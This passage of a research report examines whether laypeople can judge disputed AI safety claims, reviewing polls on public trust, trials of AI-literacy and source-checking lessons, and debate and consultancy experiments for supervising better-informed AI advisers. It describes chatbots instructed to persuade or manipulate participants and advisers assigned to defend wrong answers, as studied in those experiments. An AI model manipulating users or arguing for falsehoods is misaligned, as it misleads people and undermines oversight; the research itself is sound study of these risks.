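Under this proposal, an AI company would state next to every important test who ran it, who paid, what the testers could not examine and whether any of them disagreed with the company's summary. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 did some of this, for example by including the UK institute's findings. The weakness is that the company decides what to disclose, so a layperson who relies on it is trusting one of the parties to the dispute. Even so, statements about who did what are easier to check than statements about risk. A journalist can find out who ran a test by asking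 the testers, but checking the result usually takes access that only the company can give.

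## Surveys of what the public knows and whom it trusts

Teaching people to judge safety claims starts from what they already know and whom they already trust. Pollsters have often asked Americans about AI, but mostly about their hopes and fears. Few have tested knowledge with factual questions, and even fewer have asked about a specific safety claim while experts were disputing it. The polling company Verasight asked about such a claim in June 2026.

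### Trust in governments, companies and scientists

Verasight asked 1,690 US adults, while Fable 5 was switched off, whom they trusted more, if they had to pick, to determine whether the model was safe. According to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 30% picked the US government, 14% picked Anthropic, and the other 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

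| Question | Answers | Unsure or no opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe? | Government 30%, Anthropic 14% | 56% |
| Who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety? | Government 49%, companies 16% | 35% |
| What are the companies' own proposals for regulation mainly designed to do? | Benefit the companies 43%, protect the public 9%, both equally 15% | 33% |
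| Should the most powerful systems need independent review before release? | Support 89%, oppose 11% | none recorded |

The government's two-to-one lead over Anthropic doesn't necessarily show confidence in the government, because people who distrust both can still name the one they distrust less. In February, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked 5,119 adults about the government and companies separately. It found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. The two surveys don't contradict each other, since regulating an industry is a different job from judging one model. But at least some of Verasight's 30% were probably choosing the side they distrusted less.

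Trust in the government also depends on who is governing. Between 2024 and 2026, when the White House passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's regulation of AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Some of this may be a reasonable response to new policies, but it also fits Levy's view that people mostly extend the trust they already have. In June, Republicans preferred the government to Anthropic by 38% to 9%, although Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) notes that Democrats leaned towards the government too.

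Many people might prefer a judge other than a single government or company. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 US adults who should oversee powerful AI. The six options were the US government, another country's government, a private company, a partnership between government and business, a partnership of several countries, and no overseer. Respondents preferred the two kinds of partnership, even though they had earlier rated US dominance in AI as very important. Verasight's survey offered no partnership option, and its figure for the government might have been lower if it had.

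The public is also wary of the experts. Researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center used a randomly recruited national panel to compare views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general between 2023 and 2025. Respondents rated each group's credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct itself and benefit to society, which are close to the qualities that Anderson wants citizens to assess. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* reports that AI scientists were rated worst overall, mainly because people thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. Someone could share that concern and still believe what AI scientists say about their tests. Political ideology and media habits predicted views of AI scientists much less well than views of climate scientists. If that lasts, people may be more open to evidence about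 AI than about the climate.

Disagreement with experts doesn't by itself show that the public is ignorant. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, compared 212 members of the public with 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI. They found that 83% of the public respondents thought AI's present effect on society was negative, against 46% of the practitioners, and concluded in part that the public needs to be better informed. But the gap doesn't show which group is wrong, because practitioners have careers in the field and whether AI is good for society overall is partly a question of values. The sample was also small and mostly European, and they recruited it through mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site.

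### What people know and what they think they know

Questions with right answers show more clearly what the public knows. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults several such questions. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a reanalysis of their data, shows that 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text. Only 39% knew that AI systems learn to write by processing huge amounts of existing text, while 33% thought programmers had written down the rules. Asked what a chatbot is doing when it answers a question, 28% correctly said it is guessing which words should come next, and 45% said it is looking up the exact answer in a database. Blind guessing among the four options would have produced 25%. Regular users did no better than everyone else, at 27%.

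Mistakes like these could affect how people judge a safety claim. Someone who thinks programmers write a model's rules might assume that a jailbreak can be fixed by correcting a faulty line of code, and that a company that hasn't fixed one hasn't tried. But people could not have worked out whether the jailbreak of Fable 5 was serious just from knowing how a chatbot produces text.

People know more about how chatbots fail than about how they work. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports on a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults, conducted in October 2025. About 74% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it is definitive, and 68% rejected the idea that an AI connected to the internet never makes things up. Yet only 40% said they knew what people mean when they say that AI is "hallucinating", the usual term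 for making things up, so a quiz that relied on the term would underestimate what many of them know. But 42% agreed that generative AI systems can only do what humans tell them to do, while 33% disagreed. People who believe this may struggle to understand a company's claim that its model rarely deceives its users.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) examined which failures come to mind without prompting. It gave 960 US participants short scenarios involving an invented chatbot called Waso. In one, you are cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and ask Waso for recipes. Half the participants saw only the situation and said what could go wrong. The other half also read what went wrong (Waso suggests a recipe with a cereal that contains nuts) and judged how likely that was. In the first group, 27% described hallucination and 28% described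 some other poor output. Very few mentioned how developers collect data or their failure to disclose a model's limits.

Li and colleagues suggest that people notice the failures they experience directly. If so, ordinary use prepares people poorly to judge most contested safety claims. Users often see wrong answers, but they don't see how hard testers tried to break a safeguard or what a company left out of its summary.

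People's ratings of their own AI skills may not show how much they understand. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared self-ratings with test scores for 288 practising and trainee teachers in Taiwan. The test had multiple-choice questions set in everyday teaching situations. For the self-ratings, teachers rated their agreement with statements such as that they were skilled at using AI for daily tasks. The correlations between the different parts of the test and the self-ratings ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Even at 0.24, self-ratings account for only about 6% of the variation in scores. Short tests are imprecise, which lowers the correlations somewhat, but the relationship is clearly weak.

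Other researchers assume that self-rated knowledge is a poor guide to actual knowledge. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) presents a test that its designers tried out on 514 adults. They reasoned that scores on a good knowledge test should hardly correlate with self-rated knowledge, and set 0.20 as the highest acceptable correlation.

Zhang and colleagues also grouped the teachers by their patterns of scores and self-ratings. Among the 186 who had already had some AI education, one group of 75 rated themselves slightly above average but scored around or below it. No group among the 102 teachers without AI education clearly overrated itself, though one group of 30 scored badly and rated themselves low. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI education goes with fewer extreme mismatches between self-rating and score. But the only group that overrated itself in this comparison had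 received AI education, so a little education may increase confidence faster than knowledge. The results can't show whether it does, because teachers who take AI courses may differ from those who don't.

In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 US adults 18 short videos each, half of them AI-generated, and asked which were which. Participants got 62.5% right, having expected to get about 62%, and their average confidence in each judgment was 64%. They were almost perfectly calibrated as a group, but not as individuals. The gap between a person's expected and actual score had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, or about four videos out of 18, though some of that variation is luck. Participants also placed themselves 12.8 percentile points too high relative to others. People who rated their own AI literacy higher tended to be more overconfident on every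 measure, as did older people and heavier users of AI.

Spotting a fake video and judging a company's report are different skills, and people probably get more practice at the first. Still, the people most confident in their understanding of AI may not be the best judges of a contested claim, and they may also see the least need to learn how to judge one.

### Whether "not familiar enough" is a sensible answer

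The 56% who told Verasight they were not familiar enough gave a defensible answer, which does not prove that the public is unable to judge safety claims.

 

When the survey began on 18 June, the most important evidence was still private, and Anthropic published its fuller account only after the survey closed. Someone who had read everything available could reasonably have declined to take a side, which is what Anderson advises before experts reach a consensus.

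But someone who had never heard of Fable 5 would have given the same answer as the careful reader. That person is right not to guess but, unlike the careful reader, wouldn't know what missing evidence to ask for. A pollster could tell the two apart by asking how closely people had followed the news and adding a factual question, such as whether both sides accepted that a workaround existed. The 44% who chose a side were not necessarily rash, because they were asked whom they trusted more, and people can have a settled view of that without knowing the details of a case.

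The share of people without an opinion fell from 56% on the safety of one model to 35% on the more general question of who should have the final say. This is consistent with people distinguishing between a factual question they lack the evidence to answer and a question about how to divide authority, which is largely a matter of values. But the wording could also explain the drop, since "not familiar enough with the situation" is easy to admit.

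People can distrust companies without being able to tell their true claims from their false ones. The 43% who think that companies' regulatory proposals mainly benefit the companies may well be right, and they are at least paying attention to interests, as Goldman recommends. But someone who dismisses everything a company says has a discernment of zero. Questions about trust can't measure discernment, however large the sample. To measure it, a pollster would have to show people a mixture of true and false company claims that later evidence had settled, and count how many of each they accepted.

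Some tests of knowledge would not help much in finding out whether people can judge AI companies' safety claims. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classes respondents as highly knowledgeable if they correctly answer three factual questions, to which the answers are "face recognition", "Anthropic" and "deepfakes". A person could easily know all three and still not know how to judge a safety claim by Anthropic.

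### Question wording and who answers

Verasight described a policy of independent review to people and asked whether they supported it, and 89% did. When Li and colleagues asked participants to say in their own words who should deal with the harms of generative AI, 49% mentioned governments or regulators, 47% mentioned AI companies, and few mentioned auditors or oversight boards. People seem to like the idea of outside review when someone suggests it, but few seem to think of it themselves.

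Verasight's question also mentioned no costs. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) describes a survey by the nonprofit Fathom in which people wanted stronger oversight but were conflicted about how far it should go. Weingarten's *Most Americans say government regulates AI 'too little,' survey shows* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of respondents to a University of Pennsylvania survey thought the government had done too little. People probably do want more regulation, since different pollsters find this with different questions, but it is much less clear how much they would give up for it.

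In a small experiment, Verasight asked about a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund, and told a random half of respondents that the idea came from Senator Bernie Sanders. Naming him lowered support from 69% to 64% overall, and from 59% to 48% among Republicans. Naming Anthropic and the US government in a question about safety could easily have a similar effect, so the answers may partly reflect what people think of the Trump administration or of AI companies in general.

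How pollsters find respondents matters too. Verasight combines random sampling of addresses with text messages and online recruitment. The Wisconsin researchers used a commercial panel that matches census figures for age, gender, education, region and race but is not a probability sample, according to *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025). A sample can match the population on such traits and still differ in familiarity with AI. Li and colleagues balanced their sample by age, sex and ethnicity, yet 85% of their participants had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of US adults in a Pew survey the paper cites. The participants came from Prolific, where people take surveys for pay, and had answered an advertisement that mentioned generative AI. If even this group rarely thought of undisclosed limits, the wider public probably thinks of them no more often.

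A newer problem is that some respondents may be AI agents. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) measured how well AI agents could complete an online survey designed for humans about their understanding of AI and trust in it. Knowledge tests are especially vulnerable because a chatbot can answer most multiple-choice questions about AI, so a person who consults one will look better informed than they are. The 2025 literacy test asked participants not to look anything up and tracked whether they switched browser tabs, but that would not catch someone using a phone.

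## Randomised trials of AI literacy and source-checking lessons

Surveys show what people know now, but a randomised trial can test how much they could learn. Researchers randomly assign some people to take a lesson and the rest to take an unrelated lesson or none, then give everyone the same task. If the groups are large, they will be much alike at the start, so a clear difference in their results is probably due to the lesson.

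### What the lessons teach and how researchers score them

The European Union's AI Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that let people deploy AI systems in an informed way and be aware of the opportunities, risks and possible harms. In practice, most lessons explain how a model learns from data and why it makes mistakes, and some add advice on writing prompts, the requests that users type. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) describes a review of 126 school activities on machine learning. In almost 60% of the entries on supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples, pupils only used a finished model, pressed buttons or put a model to work. Haritz and colleagues want schools to aim openly for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what a system can do. That goal is closer to judging a safety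 claim than prompt-writing is, but they do not test their proposed way of teaching it.

Media literacy lessons deal with news and websites. The best-known technique is lateral reading, which means leaving a page to find out what other sources say about its author or claim. Researchers developed it by watching professional fact-checkers, who read little of a doubtful article before looking up its publisher.

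Researchers measure the effects of these lessons in three ways. Self-reports are the easiest to collect: people rate their agreement with statements such as "I can assess what the limitations and opportunities of using an AI are." Knowledge tests use questions with right answers. In one, people read about a company that screens job applications with an AI trained on ten years of past applications, then say which candidates are likely to lose out. Behavioural measures record what people do, such as whether they reject a wrong answer, open another website or hand over money.

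Self-report is the least informative of these measures. Earlier surveys found that self-ratings track test scores poorly, and a lesson can raise the ratings without improving anything else. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people with more AI literacy overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. This correlation doesn't show that lessons cause overconfidence, but it is a reason not to treat confidence as evidence that a lesson worked.

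### Lessons about AI

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave final-year school students in Estonia eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT. Four of the answers were wrong. Beforehand, 19 students spent about four minutes reading a text that explained how ChatGPT predicts words, showed screenshots of its mistakes and gave tips for using it. The other 17 read only a short introduction.

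Students who had the lesson adopted 48.7% of the wrong answers, against 55.9% in the comparison group, a gap that chance could easily produce. They also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, against 19.1%, and this difference was statistically significant. Discernment (the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted) was 0.25 without the lesson and 0.14 with it, so if anything the lesson made students worse at using ChatGPT.

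The trial doesn't show that short lessons can't work, though. With 36 students, it could reliably detect only a very large effect. Its results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 27 percentage points in the share of wrong answers that students adopted to a rise of about 13. Puppart and Aru also dropped five students for reading the lesson in under 30 seconds, which removed the least patient readers only from the group given the lesson. They cite an earlier trial, by Morrill and Noetel, in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake.

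TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary from a German research centre, describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau. Participants classified images with help from an AI whose advice grew worse during the experiment. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

A longer lesson did better in a French middle school. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work and fail. Students discussed flawed answers, then predicted in small groups whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it and revised it. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

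| | With workshop (76 students) | Without workshop (40 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop students rejected more of the incomplete prompts and hardly any more of the complete ones, as a lesson in judgment should teach them to do. But when Clerc and colleagues combined the two figures to measure how well students told the prompts apart, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The clearest change was in follow-up questions. Students' ratings of their own knowledge and attitudes had almost no correlation with their scores (0.01).

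The school timetable decided which classes took the workshop, so this was not a randomised trial. The classes may have differed in science ability, which nobody measured beforehand. Another 27 students took the workshop but missed the test. The test came only two days after the workshop, so any habit students picked up may fade.

In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) randomised 605 US adults. Some used interactive web pages where they could, for instance, change how a dataset sorts its examples and watch the AI's decisions change. Others read the same material as a PDF, and the rest had no lesson. Each person was assigned one of four topics and answered questions about realistic cases before and after.

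People who used the interactive pages improved on most topics, and Zhao and colleagues call the pages effective. But people who had no lesson improved too. On how datasets reflect their makers' assumptions, the interactive group went from 53% to 67% correct and the no-lesson group from 46% to 58%. The three groups' later scores did not differ significantly once the analysis adjusted for earlier scores.

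The lessons showed one sign of a wider benefit. On questions about topics they had not studied, the interactive group scored 14 percentage points higher than people without a lesson, after an adjustment for scores on their own topic. The PDF group did not differ significantly from the interactive group, so any benefit probably came from the content rather than the interactivity. The results were least encouraging for language models, the technology behind chatbots. Some scores fell in all three groups, while the interactive group's rating of its own AI literacy rose from 3.56 to 3.77 out of 5.

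The most selective effect came from a health trial. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues showed Australian adults without a university education either a short animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT for health advice. The analysis covered 592 people. On a five-point scale, the average intention to ask riskier questions was 3.12 in the comparison group, 2.69 after the images and 2.42 after the animation. Intentions to ask low-risk questions did not change, so people can evidently become warier of one kind of question without becoming warier of all of them. But these were stated intentions, and deciding when to consult a chatbot is easier than deciding whether its answer is true.

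### Lessons in checking sources

Research on source checking is older and much larger. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) pooled 64 controlled studies with 17,120 participants. The average effect size (g) was 0.42, which means that people who took a lesson scored roughly 0.42 standard deviations higher, on average, than those who did not. If scores follow a bell curve, an average person who took a lesson would score higher than about 66% of those who did not. Lateral reading had the highest average effect of the four approaches compared, at 0.55.

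Results varied widely between studies. Fendt and colleagues estimate that a similar new study could find an effect anywhere from −0.33 to 1.17, so a new lesson might do harm. They consider it unlikely that journals' preference for positive results has distorted the average, but one of their checks suggests that it has. Of the results they collected, 51% were statistically significant, compared with an estimated 16% of all the tests researchers had run. The true average may well be lower than 0.42.

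*Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (July 2026) reports a German trial that is a stricter test than most because it used a nationally representative sample of 2,666 adults. One group learned to use lateral reading to tell trustworthy news outlets from untrustworthy ones, and another learned to search for evidence about a particular claim. Both lessons produced small improvements in discernment, some of which were not distinguishable from zero. Both groups also seemed to search more. Lateral reading mainly lowered trust in untrustworthy sources, while searching for claims raised trust in trustworthy ones.

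Two weeks later the groups no longer differed measurably. Discernment had risen in every group, including the one that had no lesson, so the lessons had not necessarily worn off. The comparison group may have learned from taking the test, or the later items may have been easier. Either way, the trial gives no evidence of a lasting advantage. It also found no sign that the lessons backfired, which was a real possibility. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) cites earlier work in which people who searched online to check misinformation came to find it more believable.

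A lesson can also make people more sceptical of accurate news as well as inaccurate news. In *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate Cancer News*, Lyons, King and Kaphingst (2024) surveyed 1,200 US adults. One group read tips for spotting bad health news, which warned of bias, exaggeration, amateur authors, sales pitches and research too early to be useful. Another read Facebook's general tips for spotting false news, and a third read no tips. Half of each group then rated the accuracy of 18 real cancer headlines, 12 of them accurate and 6 inaccurate. The other half said whether they would share the headlines.

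The table shows the accuracy results alongside those for the Estonian puzzles. For the headlines, "accepted" means that people rated them somewhat or very accurate.

| Task and lesson | Right or accurate items accepted | Wrong or inaccurate items accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's puzzle answers, short introduction only | 81% | 56% | 0.25 |
| ChatGPT's puzzle answers, AI literacy text | 63% | 49% | 0.14 |
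| Cancer headlines, no tips | 57% | 28% | 0.29 |
| Cancer headlines, health tips | 49% | 23% | 0.26 |
| Cancer headlines, general tips | 57% | 23% | 0.34 |

The health tips lowered belief in inaccurate headlines by 5 points and in accurate ones by 8. Lyons and colleagues suspect that the warning about early research reduced belief in accurate headlines, since many of them described promising early studies. The general tips look better, but their effect on people's ability to tell accurate headlines from inaccurate ones was not statistically significant. They significantly improved people's choices about what to share. The percentage of people willing to share an inaccurate headline fell from 23% to 14%, and for accurate headlines it fell from 28% to 24%.

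Whether a lesson like the health tips helps depends on how many of the claims people meet are true. The tips lowered readers' accuracy by 8 points on true claims and raised it by 5 points on false ones. If *b* is the share of claims that are true, readers make fewer mistakes overall only when 5 × (1 − *b*) is greater than 8 × *b*, which requires *b* to be below 5 ÷ 13, or about 38%. If most health news is accurate, people who read the tips would make more mistakes. Nobody knows what share of AI companies' safety claims are true, so it is risky to teach people to suspect all of them.

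### Whether resistance to persuasion is better judgment

Two trials tested whether people could resist a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. The lesson in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) was LLMimic, a game that takes about 15 minutes. Players act as a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers and choose the reply that people would prefer, with feedback after each choice. The comparison group watched a video on the history of AI. The 274 US participants then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, asked for money without giving a cause, or recommended hotels.

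LLMimic reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%, though the plausible range is wide, from a reduction of about two-thirds to almost nothing. In the comparison group, 32.4% agreed to pay the chatbot that gave no cause. If the average effect held in that scenario, about 22% of the LLMimic players would have paid. Participants knew they would not lose real money. Their ratings of their own AI literacy went up, but those ratings did not explain who resisted.

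The game made players less persuaded by the charity as well as by the chatbot with no cause, and Fan and colleagues concede that it may build general resistance. In the hotel scenario, players rated the chatbot as more truthful than the comparison group did, which the researchers take as some hope. But that chatbot was steering people towards "Featured" hotels, and by the researchers' coding it relied heavily on biased information and claims of scarcity, so the players may have been less discerning.

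The other trial, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), is larger, with 3,208 Americans across two experiments. In one, 1,992 people talked with a chatbot about housing policy. In the other, 1,216 people talked with it about one of fifteen political questions. The chatbot had instructions to change their minds, and it argued against their starting position unless they began near the middle. Before the conversation, some participants read in a short paragraph that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may present only one side, and can be prompted to persuade or manipulate.

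The warning cut the change in people's attitudes by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The effect was modest, about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because most people's attitudes changed little even without it. Some of the change would probably have happened without any chatbot, since people who give an extreme answer once often give a milder one the next time, but the comparison between people who read the warning and people who did not is still valid.

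This is good evidence that a warning increases resistance, but it can't show whether judgment improved. Every chatbot tried to persuade, and no group talked to one that gave an accurate and balanced account. Orchinik and Rand also say that both sides of these political issues usually have reasonably compelling arguments, so participants who resisted persuasion did not necessarily judge better than those who changed their minds.

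Other results from the experiments don't settle the matter. Trust in generative AI did not fall significantly, which suggests that the warning did not make people cynical about AI in general. But overall trust is a poor measure of whether someone can separate good arguments from bad ones. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. This worked no better than the general warning, although knowing a source's bias should help anyone trying to correct for it. However, the chatbot's position would have been obvious after a few exchanges.

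Some of the resistance is arguably good judgment. A chatbot instructed to persuade, like a company that would call its model safe regardless, provides little evidence for its conclusion. People who learn that they may be talking to such a chatbot are right to change their views less. But the same warning could appear above an honest answer, and if it also halved the effect of accurate information, people would lose as well as gain. Orchinik and Rand call for research on this. The missing experiment would give half the participants a chatbot instructed to be accurate and test whether the warning reduces its influence.

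### Why the results differ

A lesson's length seems to matter less than one might expect. A two-hour workshop changed students' behaviour and a four-minute text had no clear benefit, but a single paragraph halved the effect of a persuasive chatbot. In the studies that Fendt and colleagues pooled, the average effect was 0.46 for courses of several sessions, 0.38 for single sessions, and 0.37 for videos or prompts that people only watched or read.

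Practice with feedback is a more promising explanation. The French students tried out prompts and saw the results, whereas the Estonian students only read. Lyons and colleagues tested a shortened version of the health tips that left out the full online version's examples and feedback, and only 49% of readers passed all three comprehension checks. Fendt and colleagues also think repeated practice may help. But Zhao and colleagues gave two groups the same material, one with interactive feedback and one without, and the group with feedback did not do significantly better. People may need to practise the very decision they will later face, though this is a guess.

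The choice of outcome measure probably explains at least as much. Fendt and colleagues found an average effect of 0.51 on how people search for information but only 0.29 on whether they correctly judge a source's credibility. The lessons in the German trial also changed how people searched but had only small effects on discernment. Teaching people to look things up is apparently easier than teaching them to reach the right verdict. Also, if every message in a trial is an attempt to manipulate, a lesson that only makes people more doubtful will appear to work.

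Whether training helps also depends on the task. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* reports that analysts improved with training. It also cites a comparison of five short lessons on AI-generated images, in which the best lesson pointed out the kinds of flaws such images contain. A fake image may have a visible flaw that people can learn to recognise, but a misleading safety claim may contain nothing false. For example, the sentence about 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak was true, and a reader could discover its weakness only by finding out which model most of the testers had attacked.

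### Transfer to company safety claims

No published trial seems to have tested whether a lesson helps laypeople tell true safety claims by AI companies from false ones. Existing trials concern chatbot answers, news and persuasion, and there are reasons to doubt that their results would apply to such claims.

Lateral reading works when someone has already examined the source. News outlets have track records, and a quick search often shows that a site is a front for a lobby group. On 12 June, a lateral reader could have learned the useful fact that Amazon had invested in Anthropic, but could not have found Amazon's report. Sorting trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones would not have helped much either, because the dispute was between a leading company and the US government. The technique should help most with claims about conduct, because conduct often leaves a public record, and least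 with claims about overall risk.

Lessons about how chatbots work may not transfer well either. They teach people to expect wrong answers from a chatbot, but a system card is a company's account of its own tests. To judge it, a reader has to ask who chose the tests, how hard the testers tried and what the results leave out. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that a benchmark score of 85% may mean little to an ordinary user, and suggests that literacy programmes could explain what performance to expect. That might help people judge claims about ability, but the suggestion does not come from a trial.

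A trial that tested transfer directly would need claims with known answers. Researchers could collect past statements by AI companies that later evidence confirmed or refuted. Half should be true and half false, with equal numbers of reassuring and alarming claims in each half. A participant who rejected every reassuring claim and accepted every alarming one would then have a discernment of zero, so participants could not score well just by being suspicious of companies.

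Participants would see only what the public could read when the company made the claim, including archived pages from other websites, so they could practise lateral reading without finding the answer. They would accept or reject each claim and say how sure they were, so that researchers could measure calibration as well as discernment. A few claims should still be unsettled, to test whether people notice when the evidence doesn't support confidence either way. Many people would now ask a chatbot for help, but its maker might be the company that made the claim, so the researchers would also have to decide whether to allow this.

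Chance would assign people to one of three groups:

- an unrelated lesson of the same length
- a short warning that companies have an interest in calling their products safe
- a longer lesson in which people judge other safety claims and learn after each one whether they were right

A second test at least a month later, with new claims from different companies, would show whether anything had lasted.

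The trial would have to be large. Suppose the longer lesson raises discernment by 0.05, about as much as the general tips seemed to for cancer headlines, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.25. The effect is then 0.05 ÷ 0.25 = 0.2 standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* needs about 16 ÷ *d*² people in each group, which here is 16 ÷ 0.04 = 400. Three groups would need 1,200 people, plus extra to allow for dropouts before the second test. This is feasible, since Orchinik and Rand recruited far more.

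The answer key would be harder to get. Because safeguard claims are easier to refute than to confirm, the settled claims would include many false assurances and few true ones, unless researchers used narrower claims, such as that nobody broke a safeguard during a particular contest. Hardly any would be about rare catastrophes. Researchers could instead build a small model with known flaws and write both honest and misleading reports on it. They would then know exactly which claims were true, but the invented company behind the model would have no history for a lateral reader to look up.

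## Experiments in which non-experts hear one adviser or two

As well as teaching people before they meet a disputed claim, we can give them an adviser, or two advisers who disagree, while they judge it. Most researchers who study this want to know how humans could supervise AI models that know more than they do. But their volunteers are in much the same position as a layperson reading a system card, because they must decide whether to believe a better-informed party whose reasoning they can't fully check.

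### How consultancy and debate work

In consultancy, a non-expert judge hears one adviser, usually an AI model. A typical session has four steps:

1. The judge reads a question with two possible answers, picks one and says how confident they are.
2. Chance decides which answer the adviser has to defend, so the adviser argues for the wrong one about half the time.
3. The adviser makes its case and the judge asks questions, usually over a fixed number of rounds.
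4. The judge picks an answer again and gives a new confidence rating.

Debate adds a second adviser, who defends the other answer and can attack the first adviser's arguments. The experimenters know which answer is right, so they can check whether judges are more accurate after listening than before.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI models. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, so a judge who couldn't find the flaw in an argument might still recognise it once an opponent pointed it out. Debate relies on Goldman's criterion of performance in argument, which he thought skilled debaters could exploit. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) lends that worry some support, since rhetorical tricks swayed the judges whichever side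 was right. The judges also tended to favour whoever spoke first.

Early experiments gave mixed results, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023 and 2024, debate between two advisers worked better than consultancy, where the judge hears only one, when the advisers could read a text that the judge couldn't see. A 2024 experiment with AI judges found that debate had no consistent benefit over answering unaided when the advisers had no such advantage.

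A company's safety report resembles consultancy because one well-informed party chooses the evidence and makes the case, and nobody replies in the same document. It is worse than consultancy in that readers can't question a system card, but better in that companies don't choose their claims at random. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant called open consultancy, in which the adviser picks the answer it will defend. This is closer to what a company does, except that the adviser has no product to sell. A system card probably falls somewhere between the two versions of consultancy.

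### One adviser against two on COVID-19 claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) compared consultancy and debate in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using COVID-19 as a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block viruses and bacteria less well than surgical masks. Experts had already checked all 121 claims against journal articles. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o with relevant sources to cite, and each session had three rounds. The judges completed 448 consultancy sessions and 448 debate sessions.

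| Judges and set-up | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| All judges, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All judges, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream judges, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream judges, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical judges, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

A lone adviser did the most damage when it argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one. In the 140 sessions where this happened, only 49.3% of judges kept the right answer. About 10% of judges abandoned a right answer even when the adviser supported it, so people changing their minds for no good reason accounts for only a small part of the loss.

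Lone advisers were also persuasive when they were right. Of the judges who started with the wrong answer and heard an adviser argue for the right one, 74.7% switched. Combining all the consultancy sessions shows how often judges agreed with the adviser:

| | Agreed with the adviser's answer before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser right (218 sessions) | 62% | 84% |
| Adviser wrong (230 sessions) | 39% | 63% |

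The lone adviser persuaded a net of about 22% of judges when it was right and about 24% when it was wrong. Discernment, measured by treating the adviser's answer as the claim to accept or reject, went from 0.23 to 0.21. The adviser therefore made judges more trusting but no more discerning. Some lessons in source checking also fail to improve discernment, but they make people more suspicious.

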